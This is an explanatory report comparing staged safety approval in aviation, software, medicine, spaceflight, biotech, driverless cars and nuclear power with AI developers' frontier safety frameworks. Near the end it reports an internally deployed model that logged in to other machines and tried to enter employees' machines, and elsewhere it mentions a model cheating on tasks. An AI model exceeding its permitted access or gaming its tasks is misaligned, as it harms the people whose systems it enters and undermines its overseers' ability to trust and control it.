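Dividing approval into steps works partly because aircraft designs change slowly. Approving a design is worth the trouble when a factory will build it for years. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, observe that traditional safety engineering treats deployment as the critical decision and gives later updates less scrutiny. They think this has worked well in aerospace, even through large changes such as the move to composite materials. The 737 MAX shows the danger of giving less scrutiny to a change that looks modest but turns out to be important.

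It also helps that metal at a window corner obeys the same physical laws in a Boeing as in a Comet, which let the whole industry use what one company had learned. Engineers can also calculate what should happen before a test and treat an unexpected result as a sign that they have misunderstood something. Tests of how people behave are less dependable, as Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds showed.

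The third advantage is accident investigation. The search off Elba recovered about 70% of the Comet, by weight, from the seabed, and the tank test produced a failure that investigators could compare with the wreckage. Without that work, officials might well have continued to trust the 18,000-cycle figure. Investigation improves both the tests and the aircraft, provided the findings become public and the regulator changes the rules.

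Calls for an aviation-style AI regulator tend to focus on certificates, which are the easier part to copy. O'Connor thinks AI developers could learn from how aviation gradually widens limits, but notes that an AI system may respond differently to the same input and that its safe range may keep changing. A good result under one set of conditions is therefore a weaker guide to how the system will behave under the next. McDermid and colleagues add that developers of general-purpose AI change their systems much faster than aircraft makers do, and that users can adapt a model after its release. Within weeks of a model's approval, people could be using a version that the regulator hasn't assessed.

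## How software replaced one final check with many small ones

Software companies dealt with constant change long before AI developers did. A large website can change many times a day, so nobody could approve each version the way the FAA approves an aircraft. But software companies once worked more like aircraft makers, writing the whole product, testing it in one long phase at the end, and then releasing it.

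Fowler (2024), in *Continuous Integration*, recalls seeing such a project in the 1980s. The programmers had spent a couple of years writing separate parts of a system, then several months trying to make them work together, and nobody knew how much longer that would take. An engineer interviewed in Software Engineering Daily's *Facebook Release Engineering* (2019) remembers waiting eight to ten months for changes to an operating system to reach users.

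### Checking every change

Fowler recommends continuous integration, in which programmers add their work to a shared copy of the product at least once a day. A computer then builds the product and runs the tests, and any failed test blocks the change. When Microsoft built and tested Windows NT daily in the 1990s, people considered the pace "extreme", according to the Agile Alliance.

Automatic tests find only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to test for. *The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development* (2021), a review of earlier research, cites several studies in which continuous integration helped teams find problems sooner. The evidence on whether teams also fix them faster is mixed.

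Companies then began to release software more often too. By 2016, Facebook's engineers were making more than 1,000 changes a day, and one weekly release could contain 10,000. Facebook's *Rapid release at massive scale* describes the move to releases every few hours, each with tens or hundreds of changes. A release goes to employees first, then to 2% of the live service, then to everyone, and engineers can stop it with an emergency button. Many new features also have their own off switch, so engineers can disable one without withdrawing the whole release. Each step is a binding gate that takes minutes or hours instead of months.

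### One update from start to finish

Suppose an online shop handles a million requests an hour, of which 0.1% normally fail. A programmer changes the code that calculates delivery charges. The change passes the automated tests, a colleague reads it, and employees use the new version for a day without trouble.

The shop then sends 1% of its customers' requests, or 10,000 an hour, to the new version. If the new version is as reliable as the old one, about ten of those requests should fail in the first hour. The shop automatically withdraws the new version if a 21st request fails within that hour. This rule would remove an equally reliable version by chance in about one in 600 releases. It would catch a version that fails three times as often as the old one about 96% of the time, but one that fails twice as often only 44% of the time.

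If failures stay within the limit for the hour, the shop raises the share to 10% and the limit to 150 failures an hour. If the update doubles the failure rate, the shop is now almost certain to withdraw it, because chance matters less in a larger sample. After another hour within the limit, the shop releases the update to everyone. It keeps watching for failures and keeps the old version ready to restore.

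Suppose the new version fails on 20% of requests and the shop takes ten minutes to withdraw it. About 330 requests would fail at the 1% stage, compared with about 33,000 if the shop had released the update to everyone at once.

The shop has to count failures separately for each version. In Google's example, a faulty version receives 5% of requests and fails on 20% of them, so the failure rate for the whole service is only 1%, which may look like ordinary noise. Google also warns against comparing the service before and after a change, because people may use it differently on a Monday than at the weekend.

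Real releases can take longer. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* reports that Amazon's cloud business typically waits at least an hour after updating the first server, and at least 12 hours after updating the first group of regions, before continuing. It may also wait for a minimum number of requests, because an hour without problems shows little if hardly anyone used the new code.

There is some evidence that this approach works. Slack's *Deploy Safety* says that the company's own changes had triggered 73% of the incidents that affected customers. Slack aimed to detect and fix bad releases automatically within ten minutes and before they reached 10% of its machines. The hours of disruption from such incidents fell by 90% between early 2024 and January 2025, dropping sharply after Slack began withdrawing bad releases automatically. Slack measured the fall from its worst quarter and had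 many projects running at once, so automatic withdrawal probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

### Do late repairs cost a hundred times more?

A common argument for early testing is that faults become far more expensive to fix as time passes. The best-known figures come from a 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm, which drew on large projects at companies including IBM and Bell Labs. In those projects, the cost of a repair rose about a hundredfold from the first stages of work to the last. Boehm and Basili (2001) softened the claim in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, writing that a repair after delivery is "often" 100 times as expensive as one during early design, but that the ratio is closer to five to one for small, noncritical systems. Good design can also reduce the ratio by confining each fix to a small part of the program.

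Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found that nearly every citation for the claim led back to Boehm's book or related work, and that the original data were no longer available. They then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, most of them small or medium-sized. The developers had logged their working time and noted when each fault arose and when they removed it. To estimate how long each fix took, the researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of faults it removed.

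The typical design fault took 11 minutes to deal with in a design review and 13 minutes in a test of the whole system. For faults in the requirements (what the software should do), the time rose from 13 minutes in the first review to 24 in the system test. None of the increases came close to a hundredfold, and the only statistically clear one was a threefold rise for faults that arose in planning and remained until programmers tested individual pieces of code.

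Menzies and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. It covers only repairs made before delivery, whereas Boehm and Basili's figure of 100 is for repairs made after it. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies found steep increases before delivery too, which is a fair but partial answer. They did not separate serious faults from trivial ones, and repair times varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate increase. All the projects also used the Team Software Process, a method with careful planning and frequent reviews, which may keep late repairs quick. Two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed the method.

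A hundredfold increase is therefore a poor planning assumption, although it may still be right for some very large systems. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) similarly concludes that the increase depends on the process and the kind of system. *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026) still relies on the old rule to argue for earlier checks in data labeling, but accepts that the rule still needs to be tested there.

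Repair costs are rarely the best argument for an early gate. In the hypothetical comparison of an early and a late gate, the harm done before the repair mattered much more than the cost of the repair. Menzies and colleagues did not measure that harm.

### When late checks are safe

A company can safely leave some faults for a staged release to find if four conditions hold.

If a release contains only five changes, engineers can quickly find the one that broke something. Google adds that small releases take fewer resources and less effort to undo.

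The fault has to show up quickly in something the company measures. If the online shop's new code charged everyone twice the correct delivery fee, every page would still load normally and the stopping rule would never trigger. But if the company measured everything, staff would learn to ignore the system because of false alarms. Google suggests perhaps a dozen measures at most.

For a gradual release to limit harm, a fault that reaches 1% of users must do roughly 1% of the harm it would do if it reached everyone. This holds for failed requests, but a single request could leak an entire customer database. Google's calculation of the risk covers only service availability, and a footnote excludes incidents such as data leaks.

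Withdrawing a release has to restore the old version quickly and undo most of the damage. Staff also have to be willing to do it. Slack found that engineers hesitated to withdraw a release until they had been trained and had practised, because they feared making things worse.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and starts while the computer is booting. New program code goes through a long series of tests, including Microsoft's certification. CrowdStrike also sends out small data files that tell the program which suspicious behaviour to look for, and it releases these separately and much faster. On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world.

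CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a feature added that February. The feature's definition listed 21 pieces of information for the program to check, but the code supplied only 20. The tests missed the mismatch because their data accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never had to read it. Several earlier files also accepted any value for that item, and they worked. The July file was the first to require a particular value, and the program crashed when it tried to read the missing item.

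CrowdStrike checked the July file, but its automatic checker also assumed that the code would supply 21 items, so it approved the file. CrowdStrike then released the file without running it in the actual program. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, the company said it went ahead because of the tests in March, its trust in the checker, and the success of the earlier files. None of these had covered the 21st item. As with the Comet's cabin test, the earlier good results came from conditions that differed from real use in a crucial way.

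CrowdStrike did not stage the release of its update. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected machines, less than 1% of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*). Withdrawing the update was also slow. Someone had to apply the recommended fix to each computer by hand unless the organisation could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. About 99% of the usual number of machines were back online by July 29.

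CrowdStrike met the first two conditions, because the change was small and the fault was very easy to see, but it failed the other two. If it had first released the change to 1% of those machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped there. Those crashes would still have caused trouble for the owners, so when a fault can disable a machine, it makes sense for a company to release the change to its own computers first.

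By July 27, CrowdStrike had added a check that the number of items matched and another that stopped the program from reading past the end of its list. It now tests every new file, including with specific values in each field, and releases it in widening stages, pausing between them to collect data. Customers can choose when and where they receive the files. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review its code. The staged release is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it also limits damage from faults nobody has thought of.

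### Approving changes in advance

CrowdStrike could change its release process without asking anyone. A medical software company may need the FDA's permission for a significant change, which is awkward if the software uses AI and the company wants to improve it regularly.

The FDA addresses this problem with the predetermined change control plan. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that a manufacturer submits the plan with its first application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

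Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists three parts of such a plan: the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. For example, the maker of a program that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new scanner models. The plan could allow the maker to release a new version only if it found at least 95% of the strokes in a set of scans that the developers had never used in training. The plan would not cover changing the program to look for tumours too.

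This moves the regulator's decision earlier but keeps it just as binding. The FDA judges the test once, and the company then applies it many times. The plan also avoids part of the problem with the 737 MAX, because the FDA knows from the start which changes to expect. But if the test is poor, the company will keep passing bad updates with the regulator's approval. The plan also works only for changes the company can describe in advance.

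### How an AI model compares

An AI model that runs on its developer's own computers meets the exposure condition for many ordinary faults, because the developer can send 1% of conversations to a new model and compare them with the rest. But the Hugging Face break-in showed that limiting how many people use a model doesn't always limit the harm.

Withdrawal mostly works too, since the developer can switch everyone back to the old model, although that does not recover stolen weights.

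A new AI model does not meet the condition that changes be small. Training can adjust weights throughout the model, and nobody can read the differences the way a programmer reads edited code. Training meant to improve a model's coding may also change how it answers medical questions. Adding a filter or revising the model's instructions is a smaller change, but it can still have unexpected effects.

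Only some faults are easy to see. The developer will notice if the model stops responding, but the server records a confident wrong answer as a success. If a model cheated as often as OpenAI's did with "calculator hacking", a trial release with 10,000 replies would contain three or four cases, and someone would have to inspect the replies to find them. Real conversations do have an advantage over laboratory tests because they contain fewer clues that the model is being tested.

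A staged release is therefore a good way to catch common, obvious faults in a model that has passed earlier checks, but it can't replace those checks. A change control plan could cover monthly updates to a filter, because the developer can set the test in advance, but it could not cover a new model whose abilities the developer will discover only after training.

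## Setting provisional rules in spaceflight, genetic engineering, self-driving cars and nuclear power

A change control plan needs a test that the regulator already trusts. Commercial spaceflight, genetic engineering, self-driving cars and nuclear power all started without such a test, so people had to write rules with little evidence. Congress put off most rules on passenger safety in space. Biologists began with strict rules for genetic engineering and later relaxed them. California lets self-driving cars onto public roads in stages. US nuclear regulators at first licensed each plant twice, then tried to settle nearly everything before construction.

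### Spaceflight: waiting for a record

In 2004, SpaceShipOne became the first privately built craft to carry a person into space. Later that year, in the *Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004*, Congress gave the FAA authority over the safety of people on board but barred it from using most of that authority for eight years. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period*, lawmakers expected passenger flights to begin soon, did not want to stifle the business, and thought a few years of flights would show which rules it needed.

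In the meantime, the law relies on passengers' informed consent. Under the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements*, a company must tell each passenger in writing about the risks and the vehicle's safety record. Before taking any money, it must also say that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. The FAA still licenses launches to protect people on the ground. It can also restrict a design feature or practice that has seriously injured someone on board or contributed to a dangerous near miss.

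The flights came much more slowly than Congress expected. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) counts 51 by May 2025, most of them since 2021. Congress has moved the end of the learning period eight times, twice by only about two months. The period is now set to end on January 1, 2028.

### The SpaceShipTwo accident

On October 31, 2014, a rocket plane called SpaceShipTwo broke up over California about 13 seconds after its carrier aircraft released it. The copilot died and the pilot suffered serious injuries. Scaled Composites was testing the vehicle for Virgin Galactic, which planned to sell rides on it.

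SpaceShipTwo had a "feather", a tail section that swings upward to slow and steady the vehicle during descent. According to the official accident report, the NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015), the copilot should have unlocked the feather at 1.4 times the speed of sound but did so at about 0.8. The mechanism holding the feather down could not resist the forces near the speed of sound, so the feather swung up and the vehicle broke up.

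Scaled's hazard analysis assumed that trained pilots would operate the feather correctly every time, although FAA rules already required the analysis to cover human error. The agency granted a test permit in 2012 and renewed it in 2013 before deciding that the analysis fell short. Its reviewers wanted Scaled to request a waiver or supply more information, but FAA managers issued a waiver that Scaled had not requested, based partly on safeguards that were not fully in place. According to the waiver, Scaled ran its simulator 1.4 times faster than real flight and used two chase planes. But Scaled seldom ran the simulator at that speed and had only one chase plane in the air on the day of the accident.

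It is hard to blame the learning period for the crash, because the requirement that might have caught the problem was already in force. The limits on the FAA's role may still have weakened its review. Some of its technical staff told investigators that managers had filtered out questions that did not directly concern public safety. Scaled also began consulting the FAA only after designing and building the vehicle, when changes would have been expensive. The NTSB recommended starting those consultations during the design phase.

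The copilot's death met the legal condition for an early rule on passenger and crew safety, but the FAA didn't write one, and the NTSB didn't ask for one. Virgin Galactic added a device to stop pilots from unlocking the feather too soon, which fixed the problem only in its own vehicle. Other companies had less to learn from because the FAA still hadn't finished the database of lessons from spaceflight accidents that it started in 2010.

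### What the learning period has taught

There have still been too few flights to tell how safe these vehicles are. One of the 36 suborbital flights, which reach space without going into orbit, ended in disaster. That is 2.8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. None of the 15 orbital flights failed, but even if one orbital flight in 20 were fatal, there would be a 46% chance of 15 in a row without a fatal one.

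NASA requires companies that carry its astronauts to show that the chance of losing a crew is at most one in 270. It accepts a calculation based on the design, because confirming that figure by experience would take about 800 flights without a loss. More flights may also be slow to come. Space Daily's *Space tourism briefly had two competing suborbital operators* (2026) reports that Blue Origin had paused its suborbital flights for at least two years and that Virgin Galactic's next passenger flight had slipped to February 2027.

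Most of the learning therefore had to come from companies sharing what they knew and agreeing on voluntary standards, which has gone badly. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that assessed the industry for Congress in 2023, did not find that the ban had helped to produce standards or prepare anyone for regulation. Companies were reluctant to share mishap data with competitors. The FAA suspects that the lack of rules was part of the problem, because companies had little reason to agree on how to meet requirements that did not exist.

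The companies disagree. According to the Congressional Research Service, the operators on the FAA's advisory committee unanimously call the learning period crucial, and a SpaceX executive warned that premature rules could freeze the industry at an early stage. The worry is reasonable, because one company flies a winged rocket plane and another a capsule, and a rule written for one may not suit the other. But the committee also said that the industry would not be ready until flights were routine, "which could take decades". Waiting that long would leave passengers without general safety rules while the vehicles are least proven.

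Congress did ask the FAA to define readiness. The agency's 2017 list of measures included the industry's size, safety and progress on standards, but set no targets. RAND found the measures too vague for a valid assessment. So each time the date approached, there was no agreed measure for judging whether the industry was ready.

In 2023 the FAA convened a committee to help draft passenger rules and estimated that a final rule would take about five years. It may not propose a rule until 2028, so binding requirements could arrive well after that. Congress could also extend the ban again, and one bill in the previous Congress would have extended it to October 2031. Meanwhile, the FAA has been working on other risks. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, reports proposals on aborting rocket flights and on re-entry risks, ahead of a wider licensing overhaul in 2027.

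### Genetic engineering: strict rules first

Biologists did nearly the opposite. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

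In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other was putting DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but researchers seem to have complied.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger, but advised against a few experiments altogether. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Weakened bacteria were especially useful because nobody knew how likely an escape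 was or what would follow, and they gave some protection even if the guesses were wrong.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this advice into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed building with airlocks, and banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its NIH money. Private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

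### The evidence that relaxed the rules

Before relaxing the guidelines, the NIH needed to know what altered bacteria would do if they escaped from the laboratory. A lack of illness while the bacteria were sealed inside would not have been a good reason to relax the guidelines, because it might only have meant that the containment worked.

At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in gut infections reviewed what they knew about K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used. It had lived in laboratories for decades and survived poorly in the human gut. Researchers had tried and failed to make it dangerous by adding genes from bacteria that cause disease. In the same year, biologists discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, which made a stray piece of animal DNA less likely to produce a working protein.

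The NIH also arranged a direct test. Under the strictest containment, researchers put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into weakened K-12 bacteria, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. They reported in 1979 that the mice did not become infected. This was much better evidence than years without an accident, because the researchers had deliberately exposed an animal that the virus could harm. The test covered only one virus and one kind of bacterium, but it closely resembled the case that had worried Berg's colleagues.

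The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several more times over the next few years. By the early 1980s, most routine experiments needed little or no special approval. The agency could make these changes without going back to Congress, and its advisory committee considered proposals in public.

The strict rules delayed some research on tumour viruses for years. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later called the pause a mistake. But in 1974 nobody had done the experiments that later made the danger look small, and the rules gave researchers a good reason to do them.

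### What Asilomar left out

The organisers limited the meeting to accidents, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg later defended this choice, saying there was too little time and agreement on those subjects would have been harder to reach.

Critics objected that the scientists whose work was at issue had chosen which questions to consider. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. There was also a security gap, because the Soviet Union was then building up a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, and a rule about laboratory accidents could not stop it.

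In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, forced a wider debate by pausing the riskier genetic engineering experiments at Harvard and MIT. A panel of residents spent months hearing from both sides, then let the work go ahead with some extra safeguards. Outsiders could therefore understand the issue well enough to make a sensible decision, which weakens the case for leaving it to specialists. In 1978 the NIH also added more non-scientists to its advisory committee.

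Still, the criticism is mainly of the meeting's narrow scope. The containment rules worked well for their purpose, and the meeting might have produced no rules if it had also tried to settle the ethics of human genetic engineering.

### Self-driving cars: three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lets companies onto public roads in stages, with a permit for each.

| Permit | Available since | Main conditions |
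|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 2014 | A trained driver ready to take over, $5 million of insurance, and reports on crashes and on how often the system disengages |
| Testing without a driver | 2018 | A link to remote staff, notice to local authorities, and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters |
| Public use | 2018 | A summary of test results, a data recorder, and the company's certification that the car can obey traffic laws where it will operate |

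A company that wants to carry paying passengers without a driver also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

The DMV doesn't give the cars its own driving test. It reviews what the company submits and relies heavily on the company's certification. The early rules set no minimum number of test miles. The best-known public statistic, the number of times a test car's automatic system disengages, is a poor measure of safety. A company can improve its figure by testing on quiet roads, and a cautious driver who takes over early makes the test safer but the figure worse.

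### Cruise loses its permits

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, had all the permits it needed by August 2023. That month the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and its competitor Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials objected that the cars had repeatedly got in the way of firefighters. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request.

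On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is the right response to many minor crashes, which is partly why ordinary driving had not exposed the fault.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public use on October 24. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the full video but had internet trouble, and that they did not mention the dragging.

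Because the permits were separate, the DMV could stop Cruise's driverless operations while still letting it test with a driver. It did this within 22 days, much faster than most changes in safety rules. But the case also showed how much the regulator depended on the company for facts. Cruise never restarted its driverless service in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

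California has since changed its rules but kept the three stages. From July 2026, police can send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before that, they couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. Companies must also respond within two minutes when emergency services tell them to keep their cars out of an area. In 2025, the DMV proposed requiring minimum test mileages before each new stage and letting officials restrict a fleet's size or operating area instead of suspending the whole permit. The DMV can also widen a company's permission, as it did in November 2025 when it approved a much larger operating area for Waymo.

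### Nuclear power: one decision or two

From the 1950s, a US company needed two approvals to build and run a nuclear plant. It could get a construction permit with a preliminary design and a plan for resolving the remaining safety questions, which let the young industry start building before it had answered them. When the plant was nearly finished, the company applied for an operating licence with the final design.

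In 1961, in a case about the Fermi reactor near Detroit, the Supreme Court upheld the practice of leaving the final judgement on safety until the operating licence. The Atomic Energy Commission regulated nuclear power at the time. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, warned that the money already spent by then would bias the decision in the applicant's favour. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

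The late decision could also hurt the applicant. Regulators kept learning while plants were being built, especially after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over in 1975, demanded changes to half-built plants, and builders had to redo finished work. Safety probably improved, but nobody could predict what a plant would cost or when it would open.

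Shoreham, on Long Island, was the extreme case. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required emergency plans for the area around each plant. Local and state officials refused to join Shoreham's because they thought the area could not be evacuated safely. The NRC granted a full-power licence in 1989, but the owner had already agreed to close the plant. The plant had cost nearly $6 billion and never went into commercial service.

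### Settling questions before construction

The NRC's 1989 rules let companies get most decisions before they started building. A company could have a site approved early and choose a standard design that the NRC had already certified. It could then get a combined licence, which covers building and running the plant. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass before anyone loads fuel. Opponents can still ask for a hearing at that point, but they have to show that the plant has not met or will not meet the listed criteria.

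By 1989 the United States had about 110 working reactors, so the NRC had a much better idea of what to ask than regulators had in the 1950s. That made an early decision more reasonable. An early decision was also harder to reopen, which investors wanted but critics worried about most.

Late changes still occurred under these rules. The first new reactors completed under them were two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which got its combined licence in February 2012. That year, inspectors found that the steel reinforcement in one foundation did not match the approved design. The builder could not pour the concrete until the NRC amended the licence in 2013. Under the old system, the company might have resolved this before applying for its operating licence, but the combined licence already fixed the details, so even a harmless difference could need formal permission.

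The builder requested more than 100 amendments in all, and the NRC created a process that let the company continue some work at its own risk during a review. The first reactor began commercial service in July 2023, about seven years late, and the project cost more than twice the original estimate. Licensing was only part of the reason, as the reactor's designer went bankrupt in 2017 and construction had begun before the detailed engineering was complete.

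The NRC could still tighten its requirements. It approved Vogtle by four votes to one, less than a year after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. The chairman voted no because he wanted a binding commitment to make safety changes based on that accident. A month later, the NRC ordered US plants, including Vogtle, to prepare for a long loss of power.

Some developers of new reactor types still use the older two-step route. Kairos Power, for example, received a construction permit for a test reactor in 2023. The two-step route makes sense for a first reactor whose design is likely to change, while a combined licence suits a company that plans to build the same design many times.

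### How easily each rule moved

| Industry | Who decided | What triggered a review | Tightened in practice? | Loosened in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceflight | Congress | An expiry date; the FAA may also act after a serious injury or near miss | No general passenger rules, even after the 2014 death | There was little to loosen; Congress extended the ban eight times |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists, then the NIH | New evidence and requests from researchers | Some cities added safeguards | Yes, repeatedly from 1978 |
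| Self-driving cars | The DMV and the utilities commission | A permit application or a crash | Yes, within weeks for Cruise | Yes, as companies gained wider permission |
| Nuclear power | The Atomic Energy Commission, then the NRC | Applications and accidents | Yes, often at great expense | The 1989 rules narrowed late challenges but kept the safety standard |

The spaceflight ban ends automatically unless Congress extends it, and Congress has extended it every time. The companies that wanted to keep the ban could argue that the industry still lacked experience and standards, so slow progress helped their case. The biologists had a reason to make progress quickly, because they could escape the strict rules only by showing that the experiments were safer than people had feared. Within about three years they had produced much of the evidence.

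## How AI companies moved checks from release to internal use and training

Much like the biologists, AI companies began by writing rules for themselves before there was much evidence of harm. But nobody could cut off their funding for breaking the rules, and they could change the rules whenever they liked, which they did several times between 2023 and 2026. Most of the changes added checks on training and internal use, though Anthropic also dropped a promise to stop.

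### The first frameworks

Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI a draft in December, and Google DeepMind its own in May 2024. Each listed dangerous abilities to test for, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The main trigger for testing was growth in "effective compute", meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods.

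| Framework | What triggered tests | What a bad result would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every fourfold growth in effective compute, and every three months | Training and release, until stronger safeguards were ready |
| OpenAI, 2023 draft | Every doubling of effective compute, or a major advance in methods | Release if the remaining risk was above "medium"; further development if it was above "high" |
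| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Every sixfold growth in effective compute, and every three months of further training (both as aims) | Release or development, unless other precautions were enough |

OpenAI's limits, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the company could still sell a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards were good enough.

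Because effective compute can quadruple in the middle of a training run, these frameworks never applied only at release. Anthropic chose the fourfold interval to fit its tests, which were meant to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute short of the dangerous ability. If a model trained with 10 units of effective compute passed, the danger should not appear before 60 units, and the next test was due at 40. This works only if abilities grow fairly smoothly with compute. A finished model can gain abilities from better tools or a little extra training, so Anthropic also set a three-month limit between tests.

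By December 2025, nine of the 12 company policies that METR compared had conditions for stopping a release, and eight had conditions for stopping development. These conditions were promises, and some were vague.

### Using one model's results for the next

The three-month limit proved awkward, and Anthropic finished one set of tests three days late. Its second policy, from October 2024, extended the limit to six months and required full tests only for a model that was "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested. A model met that standard if its effective compute had grown fourfold, judged by automatic tests in risky subjects, or if six months of improvements in training and use had accumulated.

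Suppose Anthropic fully tested a model in January, found no dangerous abilities, and finished another model in March with twice the effective compute. The new model would fall below both limits, so the January results would in effect serve as evidence about it. In a real case, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Claude Opus 4. It judged that the new model did not need the full tests, but ran some of them anyway.

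This approach saves a lot of repeated work, and the full tests were supposed to leave a margin for improvements before the next round. But like the approval of the 737 MAX, it depends on someone noticing when a modest-looking change matters. The automatic tests could also miss a new ability they were not designed to measure.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made the decisions. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) notes that high-risk cases also went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Worrying results led more readily to stronger safeguards than to a halt. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make weapons, so it released the model with stricter protections. Anthropic was right to treat missing evidence as a reason for caution,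 and it gave up much less by adding protections than it would have by stopping.

Anthropic replaced this policy with a third version in February 2026. Earlier versions had promised to pause training if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. The new version dropped that promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought every developer should do. Anthropic would consider a delay if it was ahead of other developers and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It also committed to publishing regular risk reports and a set of safety goals.

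In *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, Voss (2026) calls this a downgrade under competitive pressure. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, less careful ones will set the pace. That may be true, but the change replaced a binding check with a report and a judgement by the company's leaders. One advantage of the reports over a release test is that they can cover models the public never gets, as Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview did. Anthropic has also not abandoned pauses entirely. In November it delayed a training run and began a trial of a 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research.

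### Internal use becomes a stage of its own

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, set two levels of dangerous ability. At "High", OpenAI may not release a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", it needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

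Google DeepMind already required a written safety review before releasing a model with certain dangerous abilities. In September 2025, it extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. By May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covered some internal models.

Internal use can reveal faults. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model built for long tasks that had passed its earlier tests but misbehaved when a limited group of staff used it. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring, and replayed some of the cases where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of its bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model found that a computing resource had disappeared, so it logged in to other machines and tried to enter some belonging to other employees.

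OpenAI then let staff use the model again. The replay was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards after seeing this sort of failure. But limiting access to a small group first revealed faults that the laboratory tests had missed, which is the purpose of a staged release.

### August 2026: slowing down training

The Hugging Face break-in, also in July, showed that a check before internal use could come too late. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its next major model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. On August 18, it described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

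OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. The company's largest planned training run remained on hold while it carried out smaller runs and looked for more evidence that the models behaved as intended. Work involving Astra could resume only in computing environments that met the strictest security standard. OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first, and many tasks were still on hold in mid-August.

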